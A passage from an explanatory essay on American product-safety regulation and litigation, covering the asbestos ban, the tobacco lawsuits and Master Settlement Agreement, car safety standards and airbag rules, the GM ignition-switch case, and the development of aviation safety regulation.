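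The EPA had made its case for banning asbestos look weaker than it was. It counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, although the diseases take about forty to appear, and left the rest as "unquantified benefits". The court pointed out that a twenty-year-old starting work that day would still be at risk more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting. Nakayama (1992) thought the judges were right. Many environmentalists blamed the statute, but Rothschild, who worked through the EPA's archives, mostly blames the agency's refusal to put numbers on the harm and a long dispute with the White House budget office over whether OSHA should handle asbestos instead. She argues that the EPA already had enough information to justify the ban on costs and benefits.

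Reinstein (2016), who campaigns for a full ban, writes that the surviving restrictions covered five products, such as flooring felt and corrugated paper. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the court also let the EPA keep its ban on products that had left the market by July 1989. For the next quarter century, the agency did not try to ban any other existing chemical under that part of the Act.

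Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. It removed the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to ignore cost when judging whether a chemical was dangerous. In return, Democrats accepted wider federal pre-emption of state chemical laws, which the industry had wanted. According to *Deregulating Safety*, the new timetable gave the EPA three years to evaluate asbestos and two more to regulate it. The agency missed it by more than two years. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to twelve years to stop using it.

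The ban is in force. Industry groups sued because they thought it too strict, while a union and several health organisations sued because they thought it too weak. In June 2025 the EPA, under new leadership, told the court that it planned to revise the rule, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. But *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (Borst, 2026) reported that the agency's lawyers were defending the ban a year later. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge because none of the challengers had properly shown standing, which means a concrete injury from the rule that a court could put right.

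The judges therefore never decided whether the ban was lawful. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the 2024 rule leaves alone the asbestos already in buildings, so workers will keep bringing claims.

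### Forty years in which smokers lost

Tobacco plaintiffs had similar scientific evidence but did far worse. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer. In January 1954 the American cigarette companies responded with a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research and cooperate with public-health officials. Smokers began suing that year. By one widely repeated count, they and their families brought 813 claims over the next four decades, won two at trial and lost both on appeal.

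Juries often blamed the smoker. In 1962 a jury in Pittsburgh found that cigarettes had contributed to Otto Pritchard's lung cancer but that he had accepted the risk by smoking. Strict liability, which saved Borel's case, did little to help smokers. Most states adopted the version written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers, whose 1965 commentary said that ordinary tobacco was not unreasonably dangerous just because smoking was harmful. Smokers also had a harder time than insulation workers arguing that nobody had told them of the danger, because by then most had heard that smoking could cause cancer.

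Congress made the lawsuits even harder to win. From 1966 it required a mild warning on every cigarette packet, and a later law banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971. The same laws barred states from imposing their own smoking and health requirements on the companies' advertising. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that this restriction on states also covered lawsuits claiming that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, but it allowed claims of fraud. In that case, which began in 1983, a jury had found Rose Cipollone 80 per cent responsible for her own illness and awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The family dropped the case after the Supreme Court sent it back.

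The companies also refused to settle and contested every procedural step. In 1988 a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote that the way to win was to make the other side spend all its money. This worked as long as each plaintiff was one family with one law firm, which usually worked for a share of the winnings and received nothing because the families never won.

### The states become the plaintiffs

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the cigarette companies to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not tell a jury that the plaintiff had chosen the risk by smoking. Private law firms advanced the costs in return for a share of any recovery, and the claim was large enough to justify spending millions. Nearly every other state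 eventually sued too.

That same month, newspapers published internal documents that a paralegal had copied from the files of Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette company. In one, a 1963 memorandum, the company's general counsel wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. Only weeks before the documents were published, the heads of the seven largest tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified for Mississippi in 1995. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major firms, publicly admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer.

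Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, got the most out of discovery. His lawyers made the tobacco companies hand over more than 30 million pages, then persuaded the court to release about 39,000 documents the companies had called confidential legal advice. The judge accepted that the companies might have used their lawyers to hide research, which ends the protection such advice normally has. The May 1998 settlement kept the documents open to the public, and researchers have used them ever since. The University of California, San Francisco, now hosts them online. No agency had obtained a comparable collection; federal investigators had gathered some company papers in the mid-1990s, but they lacked Minnesota's power to demand whole archives.

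Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998 for a total of $35 billion to $40 billion over 25 years. Arbitrators awarded the private lawyers for the first three states $8.2 billion in fees, more than a quarter of what those states were to receive. Meanwhile, the companies and the other states had proposed a $368.5 billion national deal that would have banned class actions against the industry and let the federal government regulate cigarettes. The deal needed an act of Congress, and the bill died in the Senate in June 1998.

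### The Master Settlement Agreement

The remaining 46 states settled with the four largest manufacturers on 23 November 1998, in a contract that needed no vote in Congress. The companies promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and further payments for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. The payments rise with inflation and fall when the companies ship fewer cigarettes. In return, the states gave up their past and future claims for the cost of treating smokers. Individual smokers kept their right to sue but received nothing from the agreement.

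Much of the rest of the settlement resembles agency regulation. The companies could no longer aim advertising at young people, use cartoon characters, or put up billboards. They had to stop selling most branded clothing and close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, along with the research council they had set up after their 1954 statement. They also paid for a foundation to campaign against youth smoking. State attorneys general enforce these terms by going back to court.

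The agreement came four and a half years after Mississippi sued, which is quick for a court or an agency. But the harm had been public knowledge since at least the Surgeon General's report of 1964, so a strong binding safeguard took 34 years to arrive. The agreement was also made without the protections of rulemaking, and smokers, who ended up paying, took no part in the negotiations. Attorneys general have since used the same approach against opioid makers, and California went to court against the AI developer OpenAI in 2026.

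### What happened to prices and smoking

On the day of the settlement the leading companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack, then the largest increase on record. The $206 billion is about $8.2 billion a year, or 38 cents for each of the roughly 22 billion packs Americans smoked in 1999. The settlement left the companies' past profits largely untouched. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer had already argued, about the failed national deal, that payments tied to future sales are in effect a tax on smokers.

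The settlement worked fairly well as a tax. Economists usually estimate that a 10 per cent price increase cuts cigarette sales by about 4 per cent. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so the 45-cent increase raised the price by about a fifth and should have cut sales by around 8 per cent. Consumption fell by 6 per cent, about twice the previous year's decline, from about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 to 435 billion in 1999.

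Smoking among high-school students rose for most of the 1990s, reaching 36 per cent in 1997, then fell to 22 per cent by 2003. The settlement wasn't the only cause of the fall, since many states also raised cigarette taxes and restricted indoor smoking in those years. But Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the settlement-funded "truth" advertising campaign caused about 22 per cent of the decline in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002.

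The states spent little of the money on that sort of work. The federal Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30 per cent of it into health and less than 4 per cent into tobacco control, and used much of the rest to cover budget gaps. Some sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave them an interest in the companies' survival. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might miss its settlement payment. Dozens of state attorneys general asked the court to ease the requirement. With the settlement's encouragement, states also passed laws requiring small manufacturers outside the deal to set money aside, which protected the big companies from cheaper rivals. This is close to capture, and it came from the settlement's terms, with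 little need for lobbying.

### Smokers who sued on their own

In 2000 a jury in *Engle*, a Florida class action, ordered tobacco companies to pay $145 billion. The state's supreme court threw out the award and broke up the class in 2006, but it let former members rely on the jury's findings that cigarettes were defective and addictive and that the companies had concealed the danger. The Fifth Circuit had refused to let asbestos workers rely on earlier findings in this way in *Hardy*. Thousands of people then sued the tobacco companies separately. One widow won $23.6 billion in 2014, but later rulings cut the award and then overturned it. In 2015 the companies settled more than 400 federal cases for $100 million, or roughly $250,000 per case.

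The federal government was no better at winning remedies for the wrongdoing it proved. It sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for fifty years. An appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up their past profits. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first ones until November 2017.

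### The FDA gets its power

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had tried to regulate cigarettes while the state suits were under way. In 1996 it declared that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it, and it issued rules against sales to minors and advertising that appealed to them. The tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, five to four.

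Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco was a grave threat to health. But the FDA's statute allowed a drug or device on the market only if it was safe for its intended use, so she thought the agency would have to ban cigarettes if the statute covered them. Congress had passed several laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, and she concluded that it could not have meant to give the FDA authority over them. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the statute's wording plainly covered nicotine and let the agency choose a milder remedy than a ban.

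Nine years later, Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The agency can now set standards for what cigarettes contain, restrict their marketing and inspect factories. Companies need its permission to sell products that were not on the market by February 2007. Cigarettes already on sale could stay on the market, and the agency may not ban cigarettes altogether or cut their nicotine to zero. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the Act, while its main rivals complained that advertising limits and pre-approval would preserve its lead. The Act also banned fruit and sweet flavours but left the decision on menthol to the FDA, which proposed a ban in 2022 and withdrew it in January 2025.

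## Cars: fifty years of lawsuits, then a federal agency

No federal agency set safety rules for car design until 1966. Before then, states required equipment such as headlights and brakes, and someone hurt by a badly built car could try suing. Congress still allowed those lawsuits when it created the agency, so courts and the agency have both dealt with car safety for sixty years.

### MacPherson's wheel

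Early in the twentieth century, injured people could usually sue only a company they had a contract with, and most drivers bought their cars from dealers, so they had no contract with the manufacturer. New York's courts had made an exception for things as deadly as mislabelled poison, but in 1873 they refused to make the manufacturer of a steam boiler that exploded pay for a neighbour's wrecked buildings.

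Donald MacPherson's Buick was going eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and sold the car to a dealer, but Judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick liable in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). He ruled that a maker owes reasonable care to people other than the buyer if the product is likely to endanger life when carelessly made and the maker knows those people will use it without testing it again. Buick admitted a duty only to the dealer, who, Cardozo noted, was almost certain not to use the car. He also said Buick should have run simple tests on the wheel, even though a supplier had made it. The chief judge dissented, pointing out that the supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels and no other had turned out to be made of bad wood.

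A federal appeals court had ruled the other way in a Cadillac case the year before *MacPherson*. It reversed itself three years after *MacPherson*. Other states followed one at a time, some as late as the 1960s.

### Why a crash was still the driver's fault

*MacPherson* helped people who were hurt because their cars broke. But most crashes happen because someone drives badly or the road is poor, not because of anything the maker did. Even in those crashes, the car often determined how badly people were hurt. After the car hit something, its occupants hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen, which safety engineers called the second collision.

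Courts were slow to hold carmakers responsible for protecting people in a crash. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a driver had died when another car struck his station wagon from the side, and his widow argued that the frame should have had side rails. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for General Motors (GM). It said a maker had to build a car fit for its intended purpose, which did not include collisions, even if the maker could foresee them.

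Two years later another federal appeals court disagreed. Erling Larsen had been in a head-on crash that drove the steering column of his Chevrolet Corvair back into his head. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), Judge Floyd Gibson reasoned that makers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to avoid designs that make the injuries needlessly worse, though they need not build a car that is safe in every crash. The court in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* later called *Larsen* the landmark case for this kind of liability, but *Larsen* did not bind state courts. In *Friedrich v. Anderson* (1974), Nebraska's Supreme Court still had to choose between *Evans* and *Larsen*. It accepted that makers should expect collisions, then decided that the gear-shift knob in the case was not unreasonably dangerous.

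By the time Larsen won his appeal, the new federal agency had already addressed the same problem for other drivers. Its first standards, issued in early 1967, covered steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The agency later estimated that improved steering assemblies saved about 2,600 lives in 2002.

### The 1966 Acts

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused car manufacturers of neglecting safety and opened with the Corvair. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In 1966 more than 50,000 Americans died on the roads, and Congress passed two traffic safety laws.

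The Highway Safety Act pushed the states to improve driver licensing, road design and emergency care by threatening to withhold some of their federal road money. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress passed unanimously, required a new agency, known since 1970 as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to write standards for all new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be "stated in objective terms". Jerry Mashaw, the historian of the steamboat laws, and the lawyer David Harfst describe the purpose as technology-forcing, meaning that the rules would make companies develop safety features they would not otherwise have developed. Congress also let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars, which Mashaw and Harfst call almost an afterthought in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

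### Did the standards save lives?

In 1966, 5.7 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By 2009 the figure was 1.2, according to *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), a law professor's statement to a Senate subcommittee. It rose to nearly 1.4 in 2021 and was back to about 1.2 in 2024. But the rate had dropped by 37 per cent between 1947 and 1960, without any federal standards, before rising slowly in the early 1960s. Roads, ambulances and drivers were all changing too.

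NHTSA tried to separate these causes in 2004. Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002. The agency estimated that the 2002 rate would have been 2.18 without the safety equipment added since 1960. By that estimate, the equipment explains a little over a quarter of the fall, and it made the 2002 death rate 43 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

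The standards were only partly responsible for the safety equipment in cars. Mashaw and Harfst point out that NHTSA linked eighteen life-saving technologies to its car standards, and that manufacturers had introduced all of them before the standards applied and had already put fourteen in at least half of new cars. Some companies may have been preparing for a rule they expected. Seat belts saved by far the most lives, and much of that gain came after 1984, when states began to require people to wear them.

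Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, had argued in 1975 that the standards did not reduce highway deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before regulation, projected it forward to 1972 and found that actual deaths roughly matched the projection. Deaths among people in cars were slightly lower than projected, but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents were higher. His explanation was that drivers weigh safety against speed, so when cars make crashes less deadly, people drive faster, and some of the added danger falls on people outside the car.

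Leon Robertson, a road-safety researcher, replied in 1977 that Peltzman's model grouped regulated cars with unregulated trucks, and motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing fast, with pedestrians. Peltzman's data also ended when many cars on the road were older than the standards. Robert Crandall and John Graham, using data up to 1981, found some sign of riskier driving, but it killed far fewer people than the standards saved. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea on seat-belt laws, which states had adopted in different years. As belt use rose, deaths inside cars fell, though by less than NHTSA had claimed, and deaths among other road users did not rise noticeably. Drivers may well offset some of a safer car's benefit by driving less carefully, but the later evidence is against Peltzman's claim that they offset all of it.

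### Twenty-eight years to an airbag

Few people wore the belts that the first standards required. In July 1969 the agency therefore proposed a "passive restraint", which would protect people who did nothing at all. It had airbags in mind. A sensor detects a sudden loss of speed, gas fills a bag in front of the occupant, and the bag deflates again, all in under half a second. The agency wanted them in new cars by 1972. The deadline then moved like this:

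| Decision | Deadline for automatic protection |
|---|---|
| July 1969, first proposal | January 1972 |
| November 1970, first final rule | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| 1971–72, amendments | August 1975 |
| 1975, extension | August 1976 |
| December 1976, Secretary Coleman | None; he suspended the requirement |
| 1977, Secretary Adams | 1982 models for large cars, 1984 models for all |
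| October 1981, Secretary Lewis | None; the agency repealed the requirement |
| July 1984, Secretary Dole | 10 per cent of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |
| 1991, Congress | Airbags in all new cars by September 1997 and light trucks by September 1998 |

The manufacturers went to court first. Judge John Peck's 1972 opinion in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* rejected most of their objections and accepted that the agency could demand technology not yet on the market. But the agency had to test compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside, and it had not specified the dummy closely enough. Two laboratories could follow the instructions and get different results, so the standard was not objective. The agency had already admitted in October 1971 that the specifications were inadequate, and had promised not to penalise a company whose car failed only because of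 a difference between dummies. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson in a letter that the dummy became its main concern after the ruling.

The ruling left in place an interim option, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed the device. The agency had opposed it but put it in the rule after Ford executives met President Nixon. When it appeared in most 1974 models, drivers were furious. Supporters thought it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned it, along with any belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds, and gave itself a veto over future rules of this kind.

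Coleman thought airbags worked and were affordable, but after the interlock he expected the public to resist them. He proposed a trial in up to 500,000 cars. Adams, who took office weeks later, dropped the trial and restored the requirement, and a federal court upheld his rule. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 promising to help the struggling car industry, and the agency dropped the requirement. It said that manufacturers had chosen to meet the rule with automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and that most of these belts could be permanently detached, so the rule would cost about $1 billion and might achieve very little.

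State Farm and other insurers, which paid out when drivers got hurt, sued over the repeal. The Supreme Court ruled for them in June 1983 in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. In the Court's opinion, Justice Byron White counted about 60 official notices in the rule's history. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were useless, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, an option it had not mentioned. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. The decision still governs American agencies, which must give reasons for repealing a rule much as they must for making one.

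Elizabeth Dole, the next Secretary, revived the requirement but said it would lapse if states containing two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by 1989. The manufacturers lobbied hard for such laws, and many states passed them, but too few met her terms. By then car buyers had begun to want airbags, and Congress required them in 1991.

The first airbags also killed people. NHTSA has counted more than 290 people killed by airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. The agency's test required the bag to stop a dummy the size of an average man even when it wasn't wearing a seat belt, which took a lot of force. After Congress intervened again in 1998, NHTSA required tests with dummies of different sizes, so manufacturers had to design for smaller people too.

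In 1977 the agency predicted that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It later estimated that airbags saved about 2,500 people in 2002, when many older cars still had none and most people wore belts. Even at that lower rate, each decade of delay led to roughly 25,000 deaths that airbags would have prevented.

### From writing rules to ordering recalls

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst offered the best-known explanation for the agency's slowness. They blamed American legal culture, above all the way judges treated the agency's two powers. Between 1968 and 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten court challenges to its rules. Courts kept asking for evidence that a device worked in everyday use, but rules meant to force new technology concern devices that nobody uses yet.

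A NHTSA rule on truck brakes is the clearest example. It required trucks to stop within a set distance without locking their wheels, which in practice meant antilock brakes. In 1978 a federal appeals court blocked the requirement until there was better evidence from vehicles on the road. American companies then had no reason to install the brakes. One supplier's output of antilock units fell from about 180,000 a year to about 500 by 1984. NHTSA eventually got its evidence from Europe and Australia, where companies had kept installing antilock brakes, and issued a new rule in 1995.

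Recalls were much easier than new rules. In a series of cases in the 1970s, judges let the agency prove a defect by showing that a part important to safety had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It did not have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been hurt. Companies could not blame owners for misuse that the companies could have foreseen. White House economists reviewed the costs of new rules but not of recalls. The agency's lawyers and cost-benefit analysts gained power over its engineers, and it sent its enthusiastic head of rulemaking to a research site in East Liberty, Ohio. Companies recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and more than 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

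Mashaw and Harfst think this was a bad trade. A 2008 study for Congress attributed 2.4 per cent of crashes to vehicle problems, including worn tyres and poor maintenance, and about 95 per cent to drivers or roads. A standard can protect people when a driver makes a mistake, whereas a recall only fixes the broken part.

Coglianese disputes nearly all of this. If the 1972 defeats had paralysed the agency, he argues, its output should have dropped in 1973, but it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than before. Its proposals fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock in October 1974. NHTSA had won outright in 61 per cent of 23 court challenges since 1967, and it usually reissued the rules it lost with small changes. Recalls started by the agency did not surge after its court victories. He thinks a simpler explanation is that a new agency writes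 most of its rules early, and that NHTSA's budget and public support then shrank.

In their 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst replied that counting rules doesn't show what the rules do. They argued that companies stopped suing because the agency stopped requiring anything they would fight. Nearly all the cost that federal standards added to a 2001 car came from standards already in force in 1974 or from later upgrades to two of them, chiefly for airbags and side impacts. When NHTSA began writing major rules again after 2002, it mostly required what manufacturers were already doing. In 2009 it proposed a rule on power windows and estimated the costs and benefits at zero, because every car the rule would affect already complied.

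Coglianese has the stronger argument about timing, and the history of the airbag rule supports him. The *Chrysler* ruling delayed the rule by about nine months, whereas changes of Transportation Secretary delayed it by most of a decade, and the Supreme Court then rescued it. But Mashaw and Harfst are right that the agency stopped requiring manufacturers to develop new technology, and judges were sometimes the reason, as with truck brakes. Their later work blames Congress and the White House as well as the courts. Recalls have kept growing. Between 1986 and 2015 companies recalled about 641 million vehicles and pieces of equipment, nearly four times the total for the previous twenty years, and NHTSA now uses its recall power on automated driving systems.

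### When obeying a federal rule defeats a lawsuit

In most states, a company can use its compliance with federal standards as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the jury can still find against it, because a federal standard is usually a minimum. Ford's Pinto met the federal fuel-system standard in force when Ford sold it, which did not yet include a rear-crash test. A California jury still awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned when another car hit a Pinto from behind. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Some states give compliance more weight and presume that a car meeting the standard is not defective unless the plaintiff proves otherwise.

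Pre-emption is a stronger defence because it ends the case before a jury hears it. The 1966 Act bars states from setting a safety standard that differs from a federal one on the same subject, but it also says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law that judges make in cases.

The Supreme Court had to reconcile the two in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had driven her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was wearing her belts, but the car had no airbag, and she argued that Honda had been negligent to leave it out. The Court rejected her claim by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that the Act generally preserves lawsuits, but held that it does not preserve those that would defeat the purpose of a federal rule. Dole's 1984 rule had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of devices and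 time to bring them in, partly to avoid another public revolt like the one over the interlock. A jury verdict that every 1987 car needed an airbag would have taken that choice away. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that lawsuits like Geier's would have served the rule's purpose by bringing airbags sooner.

After *Geier*, a federal rule that gave carmakers a choice did not always protect them from lawsuits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger had died wearing a lap-only belt in a rear seat beside the aisle, where the federal standard allowed either a lap-only or a lap-and-shoulder belt. No justice thought the standard barred the family's claim. The government had allowed lap-only belts because lap-and-shoulder belts seemed too expensive for the benefit, and it did not specifically want both kinds in use. When an agency has made no rule, there is usually nothing for a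 lawsuit to conflict with. After the appeals court blocked the truck-brake rule, people hurt in crashes sued truck makers for leaving out antilock brakes, and in 1995 the Supreme Court let their suits proceed.

So a manufacturer that complies with federal rules can expect to escape a suit if Congress has barred such claims, as it did for some claims about cigarette advertising, or if the regulator meant to give companies the choice that the plaintiff is challenging. Otherwise, compliance helps its defense but doesn't guarantee that it will win. An agency can therefore protect an industry from lawsuits through its explanation of a rule, and companies have reason to care about the explanation as well as the text.

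### The ignition switch

Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died on her 29th birthday in March 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt spun into the path of another car. The Cobalt's data recorder showed that the ignition had moved out of the "run" position seconds earlier. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from a knee could shut off the engine, the power steering and the airbags.

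GM's engineers had known since about 2004 that the switch could slip. They treated the problem as an inconvenience, turned down a repair that would have cost around a dollar a car, and told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. In 2006 one engineer approved a stronger switch but did not change the part number, so people who later investigated why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not newer ones found no difference in the parts list.

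NHTSA also had clues, including a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash that linked the ignition's position to the airbags' failure. In 2007 the head of one of the agency's defect offices proposed investigating airbags that had not gone off in Cobalts and similar cars, but a panel decided that the pattern was not strong enough. The agency looked again in 2010 and again took no action. Its staff did not understand that turning the ignition switch would disable the airbags. The Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits its agencies, later criticised NHTSA's collection and analysis of data and made seventeen recommendations.

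Melton's parents hired a lawyer, Lance Cooper, who hired an engineer, Mark Hood. Hood bought a replacement switch for about $30, took it apart and found that its spring and plunger were longer than those in the switch from the wreck. When Cooper questioned GM's switch engineer under oath in 2013, the engineer said he knew of no such change. GM settled that September for $5 million on confidential terms. The next month, an expert working for GM confirmed Hood's finding. The recall began in February 2014 and eventually covered 2.6 million cars. A compensation fund that GM set up accepted claims for 124 deaths.

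Discovery worked here because one family persisted and found a lawyer willing to pay for an expert. GM had already quietly settled other Cobalt cases. The Meltons could not order a recall themselves, so Cooper needed the agency. In February 2014 he wrote to it to complain that GM's first recall was too small and far too late.

GM paid the maximum civil fine, $35 million, and another $900 million to settle a criminal case. Congress tripled the maximum fine in 2015. The Meltons returned to court in 2014, accusing GM of hiding evidence in their first lawsuit, and settled again the following year.

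## Aviation: federal rules almost from the start

Airlines had a federal regulator almost as soon as they had passengers, whereas Americans drove for decades before cars had national safety rules. In the early 1920s anyone could buy a surplus army plane and sell rides in it. A few states regulated fliers, beginning with Connecticut in 1911, but planes crossed state lines even more easily than steamboats. The Coolidge Foundation describes a new industry with a sceptical public, no liability insurance and no proper airports or marked routes. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), today's regulator, industry leaders pressed Congress for regulation because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without it.

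### The Air Commerce Act and the road to the FAA

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft as fit to fly and investigating accidents. It also made him responsible for promoting air commerce and for building and running navigation aids, so the airlines got public help along with the rules.

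William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and wartime flying instructor who had helped write the Act, became the first regulator. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* records that he issued the first regulations on 31 December 1926, seven months after the Act. They required every aircraft in interstate commerce to have a licence and an identification number, and its pilots and mechanics to be licensed. Anyone who failed to apply by May 1927 risked a $500 fine. MacCracken took the first pilot's licence himself after Orville Wright declined it.

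The Commerce Department had conflicting roles. It both promoted and policed the industry, and it investigated crashes that its own mistakes might have caused. After a 1935 airliner crash in Missouri killed Senator Bronson Cutting, the department's investigators mostly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's navigation aids. In 1938 Congress created a separate board to investigate accidents, and two years later that work passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board.

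The Board also controlled routes and fares, a power Congress created in the 1938 Act, and on these matters the industry got most of what it wanted. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start major airlines and approved none. Congress began to remove these economic controls in 1978 but kept the safety rules.

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, in airspace where no controller was keeping planes apart, and 128 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which gave one new agency, the FAA, control of both air traffic and safety rules. The FAA also had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, when Congress removed that duty after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people.

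### How a crash becomes a rule

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design to airlines until the FAA has issued a type certificate, which approves the whole design. The maker and the agency first agree which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets them, by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. The maker then needs approval for its factory, and each finished plane needs its own certificate before it can fly.

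The rules for aircraft systems depend on how bad a failure would be. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and no single fault may cause it. The limit is about once in ten million hours for a "hazardous" failure and about once in 100,000 for a "major" one. The maker's estimate of the consequences determines how much backup the system needs.

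When a fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or repair the aircraft or change the way they fly it. Nobody may legally fly a plane that does not comply with a directive, whereas car owners often ignore recalls.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate body, has investigated accidents since 1967 and has been fully independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. It can criticise the FAA but can't give it orders. The FAA must answer its recommendations within 90 days, but can refuse them or take years to act on them. In 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, killing 230 people. Within months the NTSB recommended that airlines reduce the flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA didn't make this compulsory until 2008.

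Under the international rules that most countries follow, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law supports this by barring the NTSB's reports, including its conclusions about probable cause, from evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts do admit the investigators' factual findings, so a victim's lawyer can use the measurements but has to hire an expert to interpret them. The bar makes it easier for companies to speak frankly, which matters because the NTSB relies heavily on engineers lent by manufacturers and airlines. The NTSB doesn't allow lawyers or insurers to take part. Victims' families often complain that the company under suspicion gets to help with the inquiry while they have to wait for the report.

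Near misses are far more common than crashes, but pilots who report their own mistakes may lose their licences. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier and told its own company, but had no way to warn other airlines. The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

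NASA removes names from the reports before it shares them. The FAA agrees not to fine or suspend a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days, if no crime or accident was involved and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports.

Reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB later found records of 85 cases since late 2021 in which a helicopter and an airliner had come dangerously close near that airport. The FAA already had the data, but it closed the helicopter route only after the collision.

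### Fatality rates, and what else explains them

In 1929 American airlines had about one fatal accident for every million miles they flew. At that rate today's airlines, which fly roughly eight billion miles a year, would have thousands of fatal accidents annually. For the period since 1968, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk for passengers worldwide in 2024:

| Years | One death for every |
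|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

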